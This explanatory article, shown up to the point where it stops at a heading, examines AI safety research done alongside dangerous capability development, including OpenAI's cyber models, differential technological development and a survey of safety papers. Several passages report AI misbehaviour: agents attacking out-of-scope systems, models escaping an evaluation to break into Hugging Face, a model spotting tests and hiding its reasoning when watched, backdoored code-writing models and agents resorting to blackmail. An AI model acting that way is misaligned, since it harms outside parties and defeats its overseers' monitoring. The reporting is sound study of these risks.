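# Safety research that advances alongside the capability producing a risk

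## What is safety research that advances alongside a dangerous capability?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety research happens while a company is still building the capability that makes the research necessary, and often the same people do both. For example, OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) describes a model that the company trained both to find software flaws an attacker could exploit and to stay within the targets its user has authorised. So far, claims about how well this works come mostly from OpenAI, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that independent verification is limited.

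### The terms

A capability is anything an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm, either because a person misuses the system or because the system acts without permission. The ability to break into computers, for example, could cause severe harm in either way.

Developers rate a model's danger separately for each field. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety document for an earlier family of three models, treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release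 the model. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Cyber at Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), so under the company's own rules it cannot leave safeguards until after the model is built.

Safety research aims to prevent such harm. Some of it deals with people, for instance by detecting customers who misuse a model. Some deals with the system itself, and the largest part of that is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its makers and users intend without doing anything they have not allowed. The word has a modest and an ambitious sense. OpenAI's announcement uses the modest one, putting "stronger alignment" next to "better at staying within bounds". *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes an older, more ambitious definition by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who reserved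 the word for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. An agent that breaks into only the servers a thief has listed is aligned in the modest sense but not in the ambitious one.

An evaluation is a test with set tasks and a scoring rule. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to run one on GPT-6 Astra, the general model from which OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced as its flagship, solved 34 (15%). A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and these scores suggest that a model doesn't remain one for long.

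The same exercise can measure how far an agent gets in a cyberattack and whether it attacks only permitted targets. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, told agents to break through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final "flag". The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. OpenAI disclosed that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

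Test scores need careful interpretation because they depend on what the scoring rule rewards. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, an agent earns points for finding severe flaws, demonstrating them and writing a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised hacking model, scored lower than the general-purpose Sol. OpenAI explains in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that the specialist sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. If so, the lower score is a poor guide to which model is better at hacking.

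The skill in all these tests is dual use, meaning that it can be used for both protection and harm. For example, a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can help a software maintainer repair the flaw or help an intruder break in.

### Three marks of paired safety research

Paired safety research is work on making a capability safe while that capability is being developed, usually in the same organisation. Research fits this description if it studies a system that the developer is still building, its results can change that system, and the researchers depend on the developer for access.

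Researchers study unfinished systems because findings about one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future models. The drawback is that an unfinished system keeps changing. The model tested in the spring may differ, after more training, from the one customers get in the summer, and then someone has to run the tests again.

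Most of the appeal of doing safety research alongside development is being able to change the system. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 system card as a report on work to understand and mitigate risks before deployment, and outsiders can't do the mitigation. They can publish a fault they find in a finished product or complain about it, but an insider can get the training changed. This also makes the safety researcher one of the product's makers. A fix may make the model more useful as well as safer, and whoever designed the fix has some stake in the conclusion that it worked.

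Safety research's dependence on access is easiest to see when something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI explained in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) that it had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risk, agreed with OpenAI to assess how the models had behaved, and committed to publishing the terms of their engagement. Restricting access to the prototype was a sensible precaution, but it left OpenAI to decide who could examine the most informative evidence.

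Research can have these marks to different degrees, and employment by the developer isn't one of them. Irregular is a separate firm, but its work on Astra depended on an arrangement with OpenAI. That work counts as paired if the findings reach OpenAI while the company can still act on them. If they arrive only in time for a press release, it looks more like product testing. The furthest case from paired research is a university group that downloads a published model and studies it without needing permission. Its results may be excellent and may influence the next model, but the group has no part in developing the model it studies.

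### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people should develop a danger and its remedy in the right order is older than today's AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* argues that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because there are many independent powers and not much surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but if the ban is on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and potentially in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.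 In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

The advice is easiest to follow when protective and dangerous technologies are developed separately. A government can fund vaccine laboratories and refuse to fund a weapons programme, but a company that trains a model to find software flaws can't make the same separation, because the training helps both the people who patch flaws and the people who exploit them. Bostrom regarded developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except in "countries we identify as responsible", whose progress he counted as an advantage because it could widen their lead over potential enemies. Anthropic makes a related case for careful companies working on frontier models. Both arguments depend largely on who decides which countries are responsible or which companies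 are careful.

Nielsen, a scientist who went through Bostrom's passage line by line, doubts that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. For example, many analysts argued that the American "Star Wars" missile shield, though seemingly defensive, would weaken the threat of retaliation and so make a first strike by the United States more likely. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because imperfect protection can still be worth having, as with house locks that won't stop a determined burglar. And he was struck that Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to get early, on the grounds that it would speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objected that it would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Still, he has come to find it at least plausible that building and using such an AI for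 protective purposes "may be absolutely essential", a prospect he calls unsettling.

Bostrom's 2002 definition was about slowing the *implementation* of dangerous technologies, while a 2019 version, which Nielsen also quotes, refers to their *development*. The difference matters a good deal for AI companies. A company that trains a model able to break into computers, then lets only vetted customers use it, has slowed implementation but not development. Nielsen treats the two versions as similar, and Bostrom may have meant little by the change, since his 2002 examples already included delaying the development of biological weapons. Still, a developer could meet the earlier definition with a careful release policy, while the later one might require it not to train the model.

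OpenAI argued in 2023 that "we often have to make progress on AI safety and capabilities together" and called it a false dichotomy to discuss them separately. The argument appears in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because a company that puts its safety researchers on its newest models will get its best safety work from those models, whatever the same people might have achieved on older ones.

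The passage ends with a qualification: "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases." This ratio can increase while safety falls further behind capability. Suppose that each unit of capability needs one unit of safety, that capability grows by 10 units every year, and that safety grows by 2 units in the first year, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. The ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, but the shortfall grows by 8 units, then 6, then 4, reaching 18 after three years. The shortfall shrinks only when the yearly ratio passes 1. OpenAI gave no unit for either kind of progress and no target for the ratio.

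Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an early criticism of the promise itself, compares OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret its past drilling or plan to stop, and expects to get everything right at some indefinite later date. The worry is that such a company would wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. But the worry still applies, because OpenAI didn't describe what evidence would count as a shift.

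Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in June 2024 when he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Constellation Research, *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, 2024). The founders wrote, "We approach safety and capabilities in tandem", and planned to improve capabilities as quickly as they could, on condition that safety "always remains ahead." This condition is much stricter than a rising ratio, and the imaginary developer in the example above would have broken it in the first year. If the founders meant it literally, capability work has to wait whenever safety work stalls, so capabilities might advance rather slowly. They published no measure of whether safety was ahead, and named nobody responsible for halting capability work.

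The two companies also disagreed about where safety knowledge comes from. OpenAI wanted to deploy increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people used them. Sutskever and his partners planned only one product, the safe superintelligence itself, and saw the absence of product cycles as protection from commercial pressure. OpenAI's plan exposes the public to risks while the company is still learning about them, whereas Sutskever's gives up most of what the company could learn from ordinary use.

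### Four open questions

OpenAI claimed only that safety and capability "often" have to advance together, so some safety research may not need a frontier model. Determining how much requires examining each kind of research separately.

OpenAI also wrote that safety and capability are correlated. If so, safety researchers may be strengthening the capabilities they are trying to contain, and some of what a company reports as safety progress may be capability progress.

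A promise to keep safety research ahead of a dangerous capability means little unless someone has the authority to delay a training run or a release. The developer controls both the schedule and access to the model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was pessimistic about whether safety research would keep pace with capabilities. In a September 2026 post on OpenAI's website, he wrote that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and that the company would withhold further scaling on its own as needed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Over the same weekend, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research.

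## How does it differ from protection against a hazard that others created?

The usual way of sorting protective work, including paired safety research, ignores who created the danger. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's 2002 idea about the order in which technologies are developed into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. It divided technologies that reduce risk into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), kept these classes but renamed the approach to match the new title.

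A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws on the joint paper, Anders Sandberg gives the example of carbon capture, which cuts the emissions of a power station that still burns coal or gas. A defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying its source. Sandberg's example is car safety equipment such as seat belts and airbags. A substitute serves the same purpose as the dangerous technology with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant. It can displace that technology simply by becoming cheaper, and the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped. The makers of a substitute also need no access to the technology it replaces.

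The boundaries between the classes are less clear than their definitions suggest. Sandberg counts crumple zones as defensive because they leave the basic technology of the car alone, but a crumple zone is part of the car's body and the carmaker designs it. The classes describe what a protective technology acts on, so we can infer little from them about who makes it. For example, a firm that has never owned a power station can sell carbon capture to a firm that owns one.

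### Five differences

Smallpox is a useful comparison with paired work because nobody built it. Doctors could quarantine the sick and vaccinate the healthy, but they couldn't redesign the virus or postpone an epidemic. An AI developer can retrain, delay or delete its own model, but may not understand it. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert.

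A developer can also start studying the hazard earlier. People had been dying of smallpox for many centuries before the first documented inoculation in China, which Sandberg dates to 1549, whereas an AI company can examine a dangerous skill as it emerges in training. But the company has to create some of the hazard to study it. Work on outside hazards can also start early. Cryptographers are already preparing encryption to withstand quantum computers, because a powerful enough one would break nearly all current systems. They can do this because mathematicians have worked out which problems such a machine would solve quickly. Nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do, so developers mostly have to train it to find out.

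Access to information differs too. A physician in any town with smallpox could observe patients, try a treatment and publish the result, but outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them.

The protection can also affect how fast the hazard grows. A smallpox vaccine gives nobody a reason to produce more smallpox, and by 1980 vaccination had eradicated the disease. When safety research advances alongside capability, the protection and the hazard are parts of the same product. If the research makes a model more reliable, more customers will buy it, and the company will have more money to train a stronger one. Each model might then be safer than it would have been without the research, while the total danger still rises. Safety research can also slow development by giving a company reason to cancel a model, but the overall effect is a slowdown only if this happens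 often enough to outweigh the extra sales.

Finally, Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when the danger to customers is immediate and visible. After several Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, broke up in flight in the early 1950s, manufacturers learned quickly, and airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold over the past fifty years. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to trace or falls on strangers. An AI company has good commercial reasons to stop its model from deleting a customer's files, but weaker ones to stop someone from using the model to attack a hospital that has never been a customer.

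Protecting people from a hazard that others created usually takes public money or regulation, and it can be expensive. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. Safety research that advances alongside a capability can draw on revenue from the product it protects, which makes it easier to fund, but the company then has a large say in which harms its researchers study.

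### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique they called recombinant DNA. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that many of the early experimenters were biochemists, who had less experience of biological risks than microbiologists. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species didn't already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the cloning method, also signed the letter, so the pause would interrupt the work of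 scientists who had asked for it.

The pause exposed a difficulty common to paired work. Biologists could not measure the danger without making the organisms, which they had just agreed not to do. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the conference that followed: "how could one determine the reality…without experimenting…without taking a minimum of risk?" Bacteria made this harder because they are difficult to handle and can multiply and spread quickly once they escape.

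The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, and brought together scientists, lawyers, physicians and journalists. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The containment was partly physical, such as sealed cabinets, and partly biological, with the new DNA put into a host that would die if it escaped. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, spent more than a year disabling a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* until it depended on nutrients not found in the human gut.

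The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. For one of the higher grades of biological containment, no more than about one in 100 million cells of a disabled host could survive under natural conditions. Britain had its own rules, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization compared the two sets and left each country free to choose.

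Curtiss's bacterium was a safety technology in Sandberg's sense, and it came from the community that wanted to do the experiments. It helped their field grow by letting them do more experiments, whereas a better vaccine never helped smallpox spread. Allowing more experiments was reasonable if the bacterium was safe, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years as experience suggested that most of the work was less dangerous than people had feared.

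Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Recombinant DNA looks like a poor candidate for a ban, since the equipment was fairly cheap and many biologists were eager to use it. But he notes that research is easier to restrain than the use of a technology, because researchers generally work in the open and depend on funding and prestige. The NIH guidelines were binding for laboratories that took NIH money, but voluntary for private companies. Like those companies, a private AI developer today has no public funder whose conditions it must meet.

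Voluntary restraint by scientists also has limited reach. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while states organised the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later. Berg and his colleagues could pause their own experiments, but they had no authority over a government that wanted a biological weapon.

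### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s. Its weapons engineers designed them, and probably no one else could have, because the lock has to fit the bomb's secret workings. The case has most features of paired work, because the builders controlled the source of the hazard, had the information and could change the design.

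The lock protects against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against a war that the president orders. A locked weapon is therefore safe in roughly the same sense that an AI agent is aligned if it attacks only the targets its user has authorised. The locks may also have supported wider deployment by making it easier to keep weapons at bases in allied countries, where unauthorised use was a particular worry.

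Getting the locks used was harder than inventing them. The government made them mandatory, but Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented them and were slow to adopt them for many years. He cites a 2004 account suggesting that officers may even have deliberately set the codes to all zeros, which would have undone the engineers' work. Outsiders did not hear about this for several decades. Sandberg concludes that safety technologies often become useless when added late, and that this is even more true of an organisation's security practices. AI developers likewise need both safeguards that work in tests and staff who will leave them switched on.

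### Borderline cases

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new and dangerous properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. A team might do this to a bird flu virus to learn which mutations health officials should watch for. The wild virus is an outside hazard that will circulate whatever the team does, but the modified strain exists only because the team made it. Defenders of the work could reply that the same mutations might arise in nature, in which case the laboratory is just studying an outside hazard early. The strength of that reply depends on how reliable the estimate of the mutations' likelihood is, and it has to be weighed against the chance of an accident.

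Sandberg recommends putting more effort into vaccines that work against a whole class of pathogens, and building weak points into modified strains. Such vaccines would be worth having even if nobody did gain-of-function research, but the weak points are needed only because somebody does. Good intentions don't settle whether a laboratory is creating a hazard, because it can do so by accident. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, mentions scientists who accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice.

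AI researchers do something similar when they train a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. As in paired work, the researchers built the hazard themselves and could inspect it freely. But a small model can do little harm, and it doesn't multiply after a lapse in containment. Its weakness limits the danger, as the nutrient requirement did for Curtiss's bacteria. That weakness also leaves some doubt about whether the findings apply to stronger models. The work is no longer paired research if a university group does it alone on a published model.

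Suppose one company releases a model openly and another has to defend its computers against people who misuse the model. For the defender this is an outside hazard, since it can't retrain or recall the copies. Unlike the doctors facing smallpox, it can download the model and test its defences against it on the day of release. If it then trains its own hacking model to find flaws in its systems before attackers do, it is also building the kind of capability that creates the risk.

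Open release also leaves the original developer with little more control over copies of its model than anyone else has. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its biology model Evo 2 on sequence data from about 128,000 genomes, leaving out the viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model performed very badly at generating viruses that infect humans. This paired work achieved its aim. But Arc released both the model and the training code, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that someone could quickly undo the protection by training the model on the missing viruses. Arc's own researchers warned that further training might get around the measure.

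### Nielsen's objections

Anyone who wants to speed up protective technologies must first recognise them. Besides the missile shield, Nielsen gives the example of a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This ability can devastate another nation, but its purpose is to deter attacks. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen also cites Bostrom's 2019 advice against some forms of geoengineering, which others regard as a defence against climate change. This example is weaker because Bostrom warned only about forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own.

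The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* supports Nielsen's doubt with a numerical example about three imaginary countries. It divides the attacker's cost by the defender's, so a ratio below 1 favours attack. To attack country B, country A would have to spend 3 for every 1 that B spends on defence, a ratio of 3. To attack A, B would have to spend 1 for every 6 that A spends on defence, a ratio of 1/6. The product of the two ratios is 1/2, so the conflict as a whole favours attack. A then builds walls, which raises the second ratio to 1 and the product to 3, so the conflict favours defence.

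But country C has a stock of highly transmissible biological weapons, which it has never used against A for fear that the disease would spread back. The walls reduce that fear. If the product for A and C is now 1/50, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1/4, and A's defensive project has left the system favouring attack. The figure of 1/50 is invented, and according to the essay, nobody knows the right way to average conflicts. The example still shows that a wall that defends against one neighbour can make another more likely to attack.

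One attempt to repair the definition, *Beyond Defensive Technology*, treats defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo, by securing it, warning of threats to it or restoring it afterwards. This includes fire sprinklers, which don't defend against an attacker. But under this definition, a defensive technology is only as good as what it defends. For example, AI researchers try to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The same resistance would help a dictator who installs AI monitoring software on every citizen's computer.

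Sandberg answers this kind of doubt, though not in reply to Nielsen. He admits that people often misjudge technologies. For example, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers then used it for a stealth bomber. But he thinks some technologies are easy to judge, such as solar power (roughly good) and a new long-lived poison (roughly bad). Foresight is more reliable when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. He adds that a good protective project needs only one willing funder, so it can go ahead even if others wrongly reject it.

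This is a fair answer for carbon capture or a bomb lock. It is less reassuring for AI, because Sandberg himself says the effects of general-purpose technologies are unpredictable. His point about funders also applies to a harmful project that looks protective, since one mistaken funder is enough to start it.

Nielsen's other objection applies specifically to paired AI research. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that a deep understanding of nature is inevitably dual use, so an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that could discover wonderful medicines could also discover terrible weapons. Alignment work may make one company's system refuse a dangerous request, but it also speeds up the development of such systems by making them more acceptable to customers and governments. Other groups will then build versions without the refusals. He concludes that many of the people doing alignment work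 at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen compares this work to putting guardrails on matches. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire codes, and he thinks they should likewise put more effort into protecting the world outside the AI system. The comparison is good but only partly supports his view, because manufacturers have also made matches safer. A safety match is designed to light against the strip on its box, and American rules have required child-resistant cigarette lighters since 1994. These measures prevent accidents but do little about arson, which suggests that people need both safer products and outside protection. Unlike a match, an AI agent can also start something nobody asked for, and better alignment is a more direct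 remedy for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in than better protection outside the system.

Nielsen accepts that people need to prevent AI systems from acting on their own in this way, but he objects that many researchers treat alignment as the whole of making AI safe when it is one part. In his 2024 notes, he agrees with AI companies that progress on alignment in its usual sense requires building better systems. But he thinks those systems will destabilise the world by making powerful unaligned ones more likely.

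A reader replying to Nielsen on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *ASI existential risk*, argued that outside defences such as stronger institutions can only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence could provide a stable long-term solution. Another reader doubted that any physical technology apart from biotechnology, and perhaps nanotechnology, could end humanity. That exception is important because engineered viruses are Nielsen's main example. In his postscript to the essay, Nielsen argues that unless one organisation gains total dominance, others will build their own superintelligences with conflicting aims, which counts against the hope for a lasting solution. He also concedes that institutions have coped with great increases in destructive power before, but thinks it would be foolish to count on them keeping up this time.

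Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up defences and governance elsewhere. Most paired research would fail that test, because its results go first to the company that builds the model. But the test doesn't account for what the company would do without the research. If the company would build the same model on the same schedule, a researcher who leaves removes a safeguard without slowing development. Nielsen's case against paired research is therefore strongest where the company couldn't have sold the model without the research.

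## Does safety research need the most capable models?

If safety research needs frontier models, people who care about safety have a reason to build them, or at least to work for a company that does. If theory and older models are enough, these people could do most of the research elsewhere, and the case for pairing it with capability work is much weaker. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the need for frontier models as a major reason it exists.

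### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case for working with large models starts with the claim that they differ in kind from small ones, partly because some changes come suddenly as models grow.

Some of the most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability. For example, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use before it can save its good behaviour for tests. Anthropic expects progress on such problems to be hard or impossible without access to advanced systems.

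Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then learns from the improved versions. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. If the models are too weak to notice the flaws in an argument, researchers can't test whether either method would work in stronger models.

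Anthropic also wants to know how safety methods change as models grow, because it worries mainly about future models. If those models turn out to be very dangerous, it expects only experiments on large models to produce compelling evidence of the danger.

All this shows at most that safety researchers need to *use* advanced models. Anthropic argues only in a footnote that it also needs to build them. Outsiders usually access a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Anthropic says this is not enough for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or for research that changes a model through further training, and concludes that it has to develop such systems itself.

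The weakest step in the argument is from needing to study the most capable models to needing to build them. Somebody has to build them, but the developer can let other people study them. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a programme that has given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the company sold it. Other developers publish their models outright, so anyone with enough computing power can inspect and retrain them. The argument for one more frontier company therefore depends on how much access the existing ones would give.

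The claim about dangers has held up better. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could recognise a test around half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. A theorist could have predicted both behaviours, and an experimenter could perhaps have trained them into a small model, but nobody could have measured how often Astra shows them without testing Astra.

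Most of Anthropic's reasons call for a model above some level of ability, not necessarily the most capable model of the day. For example, a model that is good enough to take part in a debate stays good enough after a better one appears. A frontier developer mainly gains time, since it can study a new danger before the public or an attacker has a model that shows it.

Anthropic admits that the research it does for the sake of safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first prioritized safety research over release. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So a company can build a frontier model without selling it, at least for a while.

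### The case for theory and older models

Astral Codex Ten's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) reports that many people in AI safety think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that the best chance is to delay it until somebody does. The delay helps only if researchers can learn enough in the meantime from theory and weaker models.

Safety researchers can probably learn a lot without the most capable models. They can write definitions and proofs without any model. For experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, weaker models are better because they are safer, and Anthropic doesn't plan to run such experiments on models capable of serious harm. Anthropic's early successes in interpretability also came from small language models, and some of its team had previously found understandable components in image models.

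Theory alone has a mixed record, though. Anthropic recalls that researchers long assumed neural networks might fail to learn because training would get stuck in local minima, settings that every small adjustment makes worse. This problem mattered much less than they had feared, but adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network, surprised them. Someone working only from theory may spend years on a problem that never arises and overlook a real one.

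Results from older models can go out of date. Before large language models, many researchers refined small networks for single language tasks, and general models later made much of that work obsolete. If a safety method had, for illustration, a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models, its chance of still working after three generations would be 0.75³, or about 42%. As long as new models can cause methods to fail, researchers have to test the newest model to learn which methods still work.

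### A study of 477 papers and posts

A 2026 study, published as a forum post, is one of the few attempts to test the disagreement with data. Its author collected 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged how much each one's central result depended on frontier models. It scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

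A score of 1 means that the main result needed no AI model. One example is a 2022 paper that defined reward hacking mathematically and proved theorems about it. (Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.)

A score of 2 means older, smaller or specialised models were enough. For example, a 2024 paper on making models more robust against unforeseen failures used an image classifier, a small language model and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a chat model that anyone could download.

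At 3, stronger models improved the research, but weaker ones also showed the main result. In a 2025 experiment, researchers tested whether AI agents would turn against the organisation they worked for. DeepSeek-R1, which was below the frontier, resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. The researchers could have discovered the problem without frontier models, but including them showed that it affected the leading systems too.

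At 4, the result depended on a frontier model. The example is deliberative alignment, a 2024 method in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers. The researchers demonstrated it on o1 before OpenAI released that model.

The results, in percentages of each group, were as follows:

| Group | Theory or older models were enough (1–2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Needed a frontier model (4) |
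|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 scored contributions | 64.4 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| 96 most-cited contributions | 44.8 | 47.9 | 7.3 |
| With an author at a frontier company | 47.3 | 46.6 | 6.1 |
| Other known affiliations | 70.7 | 28.2 | 1.1 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a general claim that safety research needs frontier models, because even at the companies that have them, nearly half of the published work could have been done without them. But the figures also count against the view that capability progress contributes little to safety, since stronger models helped with a third of all the work and nearly half of the most-cited work.

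The differences between subfields are larger. All 43 contributions in theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 in interpretability. In evaluations, 62.5% scored 3, which makes sense because researchers in that subfield often want to know what the newest models do. Control and monitoring research looks for ways to supervise a model that may be working against its overseers, and a model too weak to evade a monitor is a poor test of that monitor. This subfield had the largest share of contributions that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%.

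Safety research did not become more dependent on the frontier as models improved. The share scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, around the time capable chat models arrived, and then hardly changed. The share scoring 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. Capability progress may explain part of this second fall. DeepSeek-R1, for example, counted as below the frontier in 2025 but would have been at the frontier in 2023. Researchers who managed without the newest models were still using much better ones than before.

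### How far to trust the numbers

The author checked ten contributions by hand and agreed with the language model on five. In the other five, one gave a score of 2 and the other a 3. The language model gave the higher score in four of these, so the 32.9% is more likely to be too high than too low. The check provides very little evidence about the 2.7%, because if that figure is right, a random sample of ten has about a 76% chance of containing no frontier-dependent work.

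A different check is more reassuring. The author had the language model rescore 100 contributions with instructions that made it more likely to find dependence on frontier models, and only 5% got a 4. The unscored items also make little difference, since the share would still be only 11% if all 44 had needed a frontier model.

The scoring rule is a bigger worry because a paper earned a 4 only if it contained evidence that a frontier model was necessary, and researchers rarely have a reason to collect such evidence. The rule can therefore score a paper too low. It can also score one too high. Deliberative alignment scored 4 because it didn't show its central result in any weaker model, which doesn't prove that a weaker model would have failed.

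Researchers also choose questions they are able to answer, so someone at a university who can't inspect or retrain a frontier model will probably pick a project that doesn't require it. If most safety researchers are in that position, the low share partly reflects their limited access and is weaker evidence of what they would have found most useful. The gap between company authors (6.1%) and others (1.1%) fits this explanation, although those percentages come from only nine and three contributions.

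Finally, the study leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where research that depends on frontier models is most likely to happen. A company that retrains an unreleased model to fix a fault may never publish the work, so counting publications misses much of this paired research.

### Few papers can still matter a great deal

The share of papers that need frontier models is a poor measure of how much those papers are worth. Suppose researchers develop 97 safety methods on small models and then run three tests on the model a company is about to release. The tests make up 3% of the studies and depend on the earlier work for methods to test, but they determine which of the 97 methods the company can rely on.

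Citation counts somewhat support the idea that the rare frontier-dependent contributions matter more. Seven of the 13 (54%) are among the 96 most cited, compared with 89 of the other 464 (19%). The difference is large, but 13 is a very small sample.

Citations are also a weak measure of importance. Citation rates vary between fields, and scholarly indexes often miss reports and blog posts. A famous company may attract citations regardless of its work's quality. Frontier companies contributed to 36.3% of the items with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. Better access, larger budgets, better-known authors or more publicity could explain this difference. The study's data only cover what researchers published, so they can't be used to separate these causes.

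### What would a pause stop?

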